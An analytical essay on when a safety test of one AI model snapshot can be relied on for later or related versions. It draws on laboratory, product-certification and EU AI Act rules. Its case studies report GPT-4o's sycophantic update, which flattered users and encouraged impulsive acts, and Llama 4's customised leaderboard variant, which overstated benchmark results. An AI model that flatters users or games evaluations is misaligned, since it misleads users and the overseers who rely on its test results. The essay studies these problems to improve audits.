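| System prompt | Full text in an annex | The hospital will probably write its own. |
| Tools | None, web search off | A search tool could supply details that the weights lack. |
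| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, medium reasoning effort | The same weights can give different answers under other settings. |
| Safeguards | Refusal training in place, input and output filters off | The rate was 5% without the output filter and 1.25% with it. |
| Selection | Developer chose the snapshot from 20 candidates, for reasons it did not disclose | The result may be unusually good for the batch. |
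| Test | Request list 1.2, one run per request, named judge model | A different list or judge could give a different rate. |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. If one weight changes, the hash changes, so it identifies the weights more reliably than a name does. It can be stricter than necessary, because a copy stored at lower precision has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers group requests for processing. Another tester who follows the record exactly should expect a similar rate, but not 400 identical answers.

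An auditor who reaches the model only through an API can vouch for the dates, the requests and the settings in each request, but has to trust the developer for the hash, the numerical precision and the state of the filters. According to PJLA, ISO/IEC 17025 makes a laboratory responsible for everything in its report except information from the customer, which the laboratory has to mark as such, with a disclaimer if that information could affect the validity of the results. An AI auditor who followed this rule would mark several lines of the table "supplied by the developer".

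The auditor can at least check the model before the audit, much as a laboratory checks an item on arrival. The International Network warns that providers sometimes serve models in a degraded state, for example because of reduced precision or a misconfigured prompt template. It recommends first running a small exploratory set of questions, comparing the scores with those published by the developer or others, and investigating any large discrepancy. A poor match is a good reason to stop and ask before sending the 400 requests, although a close match doesn't prove that the auditor has the right model.

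### What AI reporting standards ask for

AI evaluators have begun to write guidance that covers much of this record. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who test language models, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalise results beyond their intended scope. This advice is close to the laboratory rule. The International Network, whose guidance builds on the NIST draft, also asks evaluators to explain why they left the safeguards on or switched them off.

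*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets a minimum standard and a full-credit standard for each criterion. To meet the minimum, a developer must label every evaluation with the model version tested, list the safeguards that were active, and describe the prompting and any tools. For full credit, the developer must also report the sampling settings and the limits on time and length. Its sample text, about a fictional model called Apex 2.7, identifies two versions by timestamps accurate to the second. One is a near-final version without safeguards, and the other is identical to the public release.

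Another invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* shows why a version name is not enough. The final Apex model scores 47.3% on a test under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task), and 63.7% with the scaffolding, higher resource limits and the best of five attempts. On the strict view, these are results for three different items, even though the weights are the same.

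*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for describing the context of an evaluation. It covers the system's version, the components the evaluators included and excluded, the tools they gave the system, and the kind of access they had. It also includes obsolescence criteria, which are changes that would make the evaluation out of date, such as substantial fine-tuning, new system components or a different deployment context. These criteria specify only when readers should stop relying on the result, so an auditor can state them without extending the result to any other model.

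Neither checklist includes a question about who selected the tested version. Staufer and colleagues include several questions about selection, but these are about how the auditors were chosen. A developer could answer every question in both checklists without disclosing that it had compared 20 checkpoints and submitted the one with the fewest harmful answers. A laboratory that received an item selected this way would have to include the "as received" statement, and AI reports could include it in one sentence.

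Published reports have often fallen well short of these checklists. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, on how fully they described each part of the context. All 20 gave some information about what the evaluation covered, and five described it comprehensively. Thirteen gave no information about the evaluators' access and resources, and none described these comprehensively. The scores measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that the test was poor. But readers who don't know whether the evaluators had the filters on can't tell which system the result describes.

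### How Common Criteria handles a changed product

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, a certification scheme can take over the judgement that A2LA wants laboratories to avoid. The developer first writes a security target, which names the product and version under test (the target of evaluation) and states which parts and configurations the evaluation covers. A laboratory evaluates the product as defined there and reports to a certification body, which issues the certificate.

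Suppose a company obtains a certificate for version 4.2 of a firewall with remote administration switched off. If a customer switches remote administration on, the certificate doesn't cover that configuration, even though the product and version number are the same. A hospital would be in a similar position if it bought a tested model and connected it to a search tool that the auditor had left out of the test.

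When the company releases version 4.3, it can ask the certification body to maintain the certificate. It submits an impact analysis report, which describes the changes and how they affect the evidence behind the original certificate. If the certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. After a major change, the product needs a re-evaluation, which can reuse parts of the earlier work. In both cases the original laboratory report still describes version 4.2. Maintenance doesn't test the product against attacks that researchers have discovered since the first evaluation, so a maintained certificate can cover the current version even if nobody has tested that version against newer attacks.

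For AI models, this procedure would suit a change to an output filter better than a further round of post-training. A developer that changes only the filter can describe the change precisely, and an auditor can rerun the affected tests. The effects of post-training are much harder to analyse. Firewall engineers may be able to show that a change to the menus leaves the encryption code alone, but training can alter weights throughout a model, and developers usually can't tell from the altered weights which behaviours have stayed the same. An impact analysis for a new checkpoint would therefore need fresh test results, and a certification body would probably have to treat many such updates as major.

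### When the tested version is no longer on sale

The main objection to the strict view is that its results can go out of date before anyone uses them. An auditor might spend a week testing the snapshot behind an alias such as chat-latest, then a month writing the report. By the time the report is published, the alias may point to a different snapshot, so the result would be correct only for a model that customers no longer get when they use that alias.

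A disclaimer does not stop people from extending the result. The hospital still has to choose an assistant, and if the only available result is for the March snapshot, its buyers will probably apply it to the September one. The auditor may understand the test and its weaknesses better than anyone else involved. If the auditor declines to comment on the newer version, the judgement is left to a developer that wants to sell it or a buyer who knows less.

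Defenders of the strict view can reply that extending a result is a separate judgement, which someone other than the tester should make and answer for. The auditor is responsible for saying that the March snapshot gave 20 harmful answers. If the developer claims that the September version is no worse, it must support that claim with its own evidence. If that claim turns out to be wrong, the March result is still valid, and the hospital knows whom to hold responsible. If a report mixed the two claims, it would be much harder to tell whether the test or the assumption of similarity had failed.

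I find this reply convincing as a rule for what a test report may claim, but it helps the hospital only if someone makes the second judgement and supports it properly.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* makes the developer responsible for estimating how far a tested version differs from the deployed one, and acknowledges that no established method exists for this. A developer may run both versions on a benchmark that still separates strong models from weak ones, or describe the differences in training and their likely effects. A brief qualitative description is also acceptable, so a few sentences of reassurance could earn full credit.

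In its contract, the hospital could also require the developer to state with every update whether the March result still applies, to provide the evidence, and to keep the tested snapshot available. PJLA lists retesting retained items as one way laboratories check that their results remain valid, and stored weights don't deteriorate. If the September version shows a higher rate than the March snapshot did, the auditor can run the snapshot again with the current judge. If the snapshot's rate is still about 5%, that would point to a change in the model, while a higher rate would suggest that the test itself had shifted.

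## The view that a tested sample can stand for a product line

Product regulators regularly judge a whole product line by a tested sample, which A2LA wants laboratories to refuse to do. A crash test destroys the car, so an approval authority has to rely on tests of a few cars when it allows a manufacturer to sell 200,000 others. It can rely on them because the manufacturer also has to show that the other cars match the tested ones. An AI auditor could likewise test one model from a product line and apply the result to the rest, as long as someone checks that the rest match it.

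### Type examination and production checks

EU Decision 768/2008/EC sets out standard procedures, called modules, that lawmakers can choose from when they write EU product laws. In Module B, type examination, a notified body examines a product's design. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products.

The manufacturer applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it has not applied to another, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. It submits technical documentation, including drawings, a risk analysis and test reports, along with specimens "representative of the production envisaged". The notified body checks that the manufacturer built the specimens according to the documentation, then tests them against the legal requirements. If the type passes, the body issues a certificate that identifies the type and includes the information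 needed to compare finished products with the type.

After that, the manufacturer has to report any modification that could affect conformity, and the notified body has to keep up with the state of the art and decide whether new knowledge calls for further investigation. For an AI model, a newly discovered way around refusals could be a reason to reopen the examination even if the model had not changed.

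A notified body can sometimes do without a complete specimen and examine the documentation, either alone or with specimens of critical parts. According to a European Commission paper, examining a complete specimen may be too expensive, or unnecessary for well-known products that use standard technology. This exception does not suit language models well, because nobody can work out a harmful-answer rate from design documents, so a type examination for AI would need a working model.

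Module B covers only the design, so another module always follows it to check production.

| Module | What happens after the type examination | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| C | The manufacturer controls its own production and declares that the products match the type. | The developer declares that the models it serves match the tested snapshot. |
| C1 | As in C, and every single product also undergoes tests of specific aspects. | A program checks the hash of every copy of the weights. |
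| C2 | As in C, and an assessment body also tests samples at random intervals. | An auditor picks release candidates on unannounced dates and tests them. |
| D | A notified body approves and audits the quality system for production and final inspection. | An auditor reviews how the developer trains, checks and releases each variant. |
| E | A notified body does the same for final inspection and testing only. | An auditor reviews only the developer's pre-release tests. |
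| F | A notified body tests every product, or a random sample from each lot. | An auditor tests every variant, or a random sample of them. |

Riskier products usually need closer checks. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by European standards bodies on assessing AI systems against legal and other requirements, protective equipment in the second of three risk categories needs modules B and C. Equipment in the third needs module B and either C2 or D.

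Module F most resembles the sampling calculations for checkpoints. The manufacturer has to keep each lot homogeneous, and the notified body draws a random sample from the lot and tests every product in that sample. If the lot passes, all its products count as approved, including the untested ones, except any that failed testing. If lots fail often, the notified body may suspend this kind of sampling. A lot can evidently pass with some defective products in it, which would worry an auditor looking for a single dangerous checkpoint.

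Vehicle law follows the same pattern. Before an authority approves a new type of car, it checks that the manufacturer has arrangements to keep later cars the same, which regulators call conformity of production. Once production starts, the authority periodically checks that these arrangements still work, and it can have cars from the line tested. If the factory switches to a cheaper brake pad, the original brake test result no longer applies to the cars customers get, and production checks are supposed to catch this.

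These checks provide a figure for s, the spread between items, which the auditor in the 5% example had to assume. A test of a few cars can cover 200,000 others because the manufacturer has evidence that s is small, meaning that its cars barely differ. An AI developer that wants a sample to represent its product line needs similar evidence about its models.

### Why makers of medical software avoid this route

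The CEN-CENELEC report CEN/CLC/TR 17894 has a clause called "Conformity assessment of representative AI system (aka 'sampling')". The free preview lists the clause's title in the table of contents but doesn't include its text. The title shows that the committee considered assessing one AI system as a representative of others, but it doesn't show what the committee concluded.

The preview's discussion of medical software is less encouraging for the type view. EU law allows makers of medical devices that contain software to use type examination followed by production checks, but CEN-CENELEC reports that none are known to do so. Under the older medical device rules, notified bodies expected software makers to also have a full quality assurance system covering design and development. They reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so product tests and production control give too little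 assurance. They wanted to assess how the manufacturer develops the software and monitors it after release.

A factory can build a good design badly, and production checks look for such failures. Copying software, including a language model, rarely introduces errors, so most of the uncertainty is about how the original behaves in situations that nobody tested. A production check can show that the hospital's copy matches the tested snapshot, but both will have any fault that the 400 requests missed.

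The EU's AI Act also relies less on specimens than car regulation does. In the February 2024 version, which CEN-CENELEC analysed, the Act's own procedures for high-risk AI systems correspond to modules A and H1. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own design and production. In module H1, a notified body assesses the full quality system and examines the design, but no specimen represents later production. Type examination can still apply to AI inside products such as machinery or radio equipment, because these products follow the procedures in their own laws.

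### What would count as the production line

A car factory builds one design thousands of times. Several processes in AI development resemble this, and they produce very different amounts of variation.

Copies of a single model snapshot are the closest match to units in a product line. A provider loads the snapshot onto many servers, and a program can compare hashes to confirm that every copy has the same weights. Apart from small numerical differences, a test of one copy should hold for the others if the settings are the same. Testing 59 copies and finding no defect would tell an auditor little more about the model than testing one, because all 59 are the same model. Such a sample would mainly help to find misconfigured servers.

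A developer could also repeat a training run with the same data and code. The runs normally start from different random numbers, so they end with different weights, and the resulting models may behave differently. To present ten runs as one lot under a rule like module F, the developer would first have to show that they are homogeneous. The largest models are so expensive to train that there may be only one full pre-training run. In that case, most of the related models come from deliberately different post-training recipes.

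Regional and customer variants are closer to what a company means by a product line. Some share their weights and differ only in language settings, system prompts or filters. An auditor could test the shared snapshot thoroughly and then test the added parts, much as a notified body can examine a product's critical parts. The auditor would also have to test some complete variants, because the parts can affect one another. For example, if a hospital writes in its system prompt that all users are doctors, the model might answer questions that it would otherwise decline. Fine-tuning for a customer changes the weights, so a fine-tuned variant needs its own tests until the developer has evidence that this kind of fine-tuning does not change the harmful-answer rate.

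Product lines often include smaller models as well. A developer can make one by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. The small model has different weights and may imitate the larger model's ordinary answers well but its refusals badly. It therefore needs its own type examination, much as a small car needs its own crash test even if a larger car with the same badge has been tested.

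### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Even if everyone agrees on what the product line includes, the developer may submit an unusual sample. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with publicly downloadable weights, and cited a score from LMArena in its announcement. LMArena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and now Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from the results of their matches.

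Meta's announcement, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many users assumed it was the public release, even though Meta had labelled it experimental. They soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers from the leaderboard.

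LMArena then added the public version, which came 32nd (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). The Decoder cautions that score differences on the leaderboard are often marginal, so a drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

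The score of 1417 was for the experimental version, but many readers applied it to the public one. In a type examination, the notified body would have compared the specimen with the documentation for the planned product, and a later production check would have compared the published weights with the tested ones. Either step could have revealed the difference before customers relied on the score. The case therefore supports these checks more than it weakens the argument for type examination.

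### Choosing the best of many variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the developer's choice of specimen was a wider problem on the same leaderboard. They used a random sample of its votes from January to March 2025 to count the unreleased models that companies were testing under anonymous names. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that process images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Companies could test many variants in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred.

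The paper does not show how much Meta gained from this, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' final scores. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

A developer that publishes only its best score can benefit from real differences between the variants and from luck. Each score contains some random error because each variant meets different voters and opponents. Even if all the variants are equally good, the highest score will on average be too high. With 27 such variants and independent errors that follow a bell curve, it is on average about two standard deviations above the true value.

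To see the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. In its published reply, Arena correctly objected that the gap is ordinary statistical noise, since the uncertainty intervals overlap, but a developer that can hide the lower score still benefits from that noise. The margins of error were about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

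Arena estimates a smaller gain, about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. It also criticises a simulation in the paper, in which the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. The paper reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Neither figure is a good guide to what a company gained in practice.

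Singh and colleagues also submitted two variants of a larger Cohere model that had both done well in internal tests. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. Their confidence intervals overlap slightly too, so some of the difference may be due to chance, but a real difference between post-training variants would not be surprising.

Arena argues that private testing benefits everyone because it helps developers find their best models. This defence is reasonable when the developer releases the winning variant and new votes have removed the effect of luck. The score is then a fair result for the released model, but not for the other 26 variants.

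The site has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, requires a developer whose model is available early on the site to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the planned release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Scores from before the release stay preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt for the test of a public model, but a later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the sentence allowing this. Both versions still allow private tests of several variants. Like module C, the written confirmation rests on the developer's own word.

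### Drawing the sample from a declared list

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. This would make selection visible. An auditor making a claim about a product line should also not let the developer choose the sample.

Before the test, the developer would list every variant the claim is meant to cover, with a hash of its weights, its system prompt and a description of how its training differed from the others'. The auditor would then divide the list into groups of similar variants, test a random sample from each group, and report every result, including those for variants the developer later withdraws.

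Suppose the list has 12 variants. Eight share one snapshot and differ only in language settings and system prompts, three are fine-tuned versions for customers, and one is a small distilled model. If the auditor treats all 12 as a single lot and draws three, there is a 25% chance that all three share the same weights, and a 75% chance that the distilled model is left out. The auditor would do better to draw three of the eight variants that share a snapshot and test all four of the others. This takes 2,800 requests at 400 per variant, and the auditor no longer has to assume that the fine-tuned and distilled models behave like the rest.

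This depends on the list being complete, which an outsider with only public access to the models can't check. Under module D, the manufacturer must give the notified body access to its production and testing sites and its quality records, and the body can make unannounced visits and test products on site. An AI auditor would need comparable access to the developer's training and release records to find variants the developer left out.

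The developer might also run private tests first and list only the variants that did well. This does little harm if the auditor runs new tests and the claim covers only the variants on the list. The hospital then has to check that the assistant it is buying is on the list. If the developer fine-tuned a version for the hospital after the audit, that version won't be listed, so the hospital should ask for a separate test.

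## The view that a result survives changes kept within set limits

An auditor's list of variants can be out of date within weeks because developers keep changing their models. If every change cancelled the previous audit, the hospital would rarely have a valid result for the assistant it was using.

The developer and the auditor could instead agree beforehand which changes the result will survive. They would describe the permitted changes, choose the tests that each new version must pass, and set the passing limits. The March audit would then cover any later version that met these conditions, and any other version would need its own audit. Type examination also requires manufacturers to report changes, but here the assessor approves some changes in advance.

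Agreeing on the limits early stops the developer from deciding, after seeing the results, that a change was minor. It also makes repairs easier. A developer that had to commission a new audit for every bug fix might leave more faults in place.

But the auditor would then be vouching for every version that is made under the plan and passes its tests, rather than reporting that one snapshot gave harmful answers to 5% of requests. Some of those versions don't exist yet, so the claim has to rest mainly on the plan's tests and much less on the original 400 trials.

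### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical software in advance. Normally a manufacturer has to apply again before it significantly modifies a device. With a predetermined change control plan, it can make modifications that the FDA authorised as part of the first application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that plans are available for devices on any of the FDA's main routes to market. The agency published its guidance in December 2024 and, according to the National Law Review, issued a further version in August 2025.

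Vecchione summarises the three parts of a plan in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. In the FDA's terms, the description of modifications covers the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and the impact assessment covers their effects.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, uses an invented device to show how such a plan could work. (The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank, with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) A hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk of death or serious complications after surgery. Its maker recalibrates the model on a larger, more recent group of patients, which improves its accuracy for the elderly. The update falls within a plan the maker declared in advance. The table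 fills in the three parts with further invented details and adds a version for the chat assistant.

| Part of the plan | Surgical risk software | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Recalibration on recent patients, with no new inputs and no new use | Further post-training and changes to the output filter, but no new tools |
| Modification protocol | Which records to train on, which to keep for testing, what accuracy each age group must reach, and how to withdraw a bad update | 400 fresh requests for each version, a named judge, and release only if the whole uncertainty interval is below 8% |
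| Impact assessment | Whether better scores for the elderly could mean worse ones for others, and which other systems use the scores | Whether fewer unnecessary refusals could mean more harmful answers, including under the hospital's own system prompt |

In Schnurr's example, the update causes trouble even though it follows the plan. A second system monitors patients on the ward and sets off alarms sooner for those the surgical software rated high-risk. After the recalibration, the same score refers to a different group of patients. If a frail patient now gets a lower score, the ward system may wait longer to raise an alarm, although nobody has changed that system. The maker of the surgical software could test the software's accuracy thoroughly and not notice this. A hospital that feeds its assistant's summaries into other software could have the same problem.

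Updates to the surgical software are also much easier to plan for than updates to the assistant. The software produces one number, and doctors later find out whether the patient had complications, so its maker can define precisely what counts as a good update. An assistant can answer almost any question in almost any way, and 400 requests about dangerous subjects test only a small part of what an update might change.

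### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, quotes the relevant articles. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment.

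Article 43(4) adds a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation at the initial assessment.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is therefore unclear how strictly authorities will read a provider's list of planned changes.

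How much can change while the result still holds depends on how broad that list can be. In another of Schnurr's examples, a vendor sells recruitment software built on a general-purpose language model, then replaces the model with a newer one, which significantly affects the software's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor anticipated such an update in the initial assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the assessment. A vendor that wrote "we may replace the language model with a later version" would have covered almost any later model. An assessor should accept such a broad entry only if the vendor also commits to tests that would catch a bad replacement.

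In principle, a developer could calculate how far a given amount of fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour, and have that range assessed before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating that range and doubt that one will appear soon. The lack of one is a serious problem for a plan that limits only the amount or type of training. It matters less if the developer has to test every new version before release, because then nobody needs to predict the result.

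### When a changed model is legally the same model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which have no single intended purpose. For these, regulators first have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set different criteria for changes made by the original developer and those made by other companies.

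*EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that a model always remains the same model when its original developer continues to work on it. This covers everything the developer builds on one large pre-training run, including fine-tuning, before and after release.

Another company that modifies the model can become the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Companies often don't know that figure, and if they can't estimate it, they use a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission's *General FAQ* says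 companies will cross the threshold only in exceptional circumstances.

The Commission wrote these rules to settle who has which legal duties, and they seem sensible for that, because it would be excessive to give every company that fine-tunes a model all the duties of a company that trained one from scratch. But an auditor can't use the rules to decide how long a test result stays valid. The March and September versions of the hospital's assistant would legally be the same model if they came from the same pre-training run, even if the developer had doubled the rate of harmful answers in between.

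### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to a rule for extending results. Groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others wrote its safety chapter for developers of models with systemic risk, which means a risk of large-scale harm, for example from help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but following it is not conclusive proof.

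Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer can have lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains models called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it may have fewer duties for Sonnet.

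The reference model must normally have been through a full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, the body that oversees these models. The developer also has to know the reference model well, which the code takes for granted if the developer made it. The new model then has to meet three conditions, set out in an appendix that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
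- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on short benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

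The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the assessments it skipped.

Models on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, as long as there is no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. Calling a new model "similarly safe" to one of these may mean only that it resembles a model nobody has examined closely.

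One benefit for the developer is that it does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. It may also not need independent external evaluators, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. In that case, the developer's judgement that two models are similar replaces an outside test.

Showing that a new version is no worse than an old one also takes more evidence than people might expect. Suppose the auditor sends 400 requests to each version of the assistant and measures 5% both times. If the two sets of requests are independent, the standard uncertainty of the difference is

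u = √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95/400) ≈ 1.54 points

With a coverage factor of 2, the difference is 0 ± 3.1 points, so the new version's rate could still be 3 points higher. To rule out an increase of more than 1 point, the auditor would need about 3,800 requests per version. Using the same requests for both can reduce this number if the versions tend to fail on the same ones. The hospital's 8% limit takes fewer requests to check, because 400 requests to the new version alone can be enough for it to pass, as they were for the old one.

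The code also has rules for when an old assessment expires. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. It must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, or if it has other reasonable grounds to believe the case has been materially undermined. Such grounds include further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do. When the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, though it can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, for instance after a certain time or amount of training.

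This is quite close to a change control plan. The main difference is that the developer decides whether a change is material and can only act on changes it has noticed.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI failed to notice such a change in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

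A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed. GPT-4o had already received several major updates since its launch in May 2024, each involving new post-training. In post-training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

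OpenAI had a fairly thorough process for checking updates before release.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
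| Expert spot checks | Hands-on use by experienced staff | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None was part of the release process | No result |

OpenAI had to decide whether to release the update, which had scored well but made a few testers uneasy. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

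OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An auditor who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT on the Wednesday before the release, the Saturday after it and early that Monday could have examined three different systems under the same name.

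### Whether limits on compute or design predict behaviour

A plan agreed in advance probably wouldn't have stopped the April update if it limited only the model's design. OpenAI describes new post-training and reward signals for an existing model, the sort of routine improvement a developer would want such a plan to permit. The EU's compute threshold wouldn't have stopped the update either, even if the threshold had existed then, because it doesn't apply to the original developer.

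The emergency fix is even stronger evidence against relying on compute. OpenAI noticeably changed the model's behaviour within hours by rewriting its system prompt, without any training. Under a limit on training compute, this would count as no change.

Design limits work for some changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues list several that cannot substantially alter behaviour, such as moving a model to different chips or using a faster algorithm, provided the outputs stay the same. An auditor could approve these in advance with little risk. For fine-tuning, unlearning (making a model lose particular information) and storing weights at lower precision, they say researchers need to measure how the size of a modification relates to the change in behaviour before anyone can predict one from the other. A threshold could then be useful as a quick first check, but for now little evidence supports it.

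They also describe two ways to measure a change in behaviour directly. One is to score both versions on several broad capabilities and add up the absolute differences:

d = |difference in capability 1| + |difference in capability 2| + …

Suppose one update changes each of four scores by 1 point, and another changes a single score by 4 points. The sum of the changes is 4 in both cases. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because small changes in the same direction add up over successive updates. They also consider the largest single change, which is 1 for the first update and 4 for the second. An auditor who worries about one dangerous capability should use the largest change, because under the sum, a sudden jump in that capability could stay within a limit meant for several small changes.

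The other method compares individual answers. Two versions can have the same score and still disagree on many questions, so researchers use a measure called CAPA, which adjusts the agreement between them for chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 90% of the time. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. CAPA is then about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement. An auditor who looked only at the scores would see no change, even though the versions choose different options on one question in ten.

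Neither measure would necessarily have caught the April update. GPT-4o may have been as good at mathematics and coding as before, and a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a model flatters people. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies to the profile of its capabilities, but leave this for future work.

### Writing behavioural tests into the limits

Supporters of change plans can reply that the April update is an argument for a better plan. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. If the plan had required a test for each behaviour in that document, it would have included a sycophancy test, and a failure would have blocked the release. OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process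 and treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch.

This reply is persuasive for behaviours that someone has already thought of. The tests still need to meet several conditions, some of which OpenAI's process did not meet in April 2025.

The developer should run the tests on the finished version, with all the changes combined, and keep them separate from the training. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as a reward signal and as a measure in its A/B tests, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in both. For the same reason, the hospital's auditor shouldn't give the developer the 400 requests in advance. The plan can fix how the auditor chooses requests and what counts as a pass, and the auditor can then draw new requests for each version.

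Each version also needs to be compared with the right baseline. Suppose the plan allows every update to raise the harmful-answer rate by up to 1 point over the previous version. The rate could rise from 5% to 9% after four updates and exceed the hospital's limit, even though every update followed the plan. Setting a fixed limit of 8%, or comparing every version with the March snapshot, prevents this.

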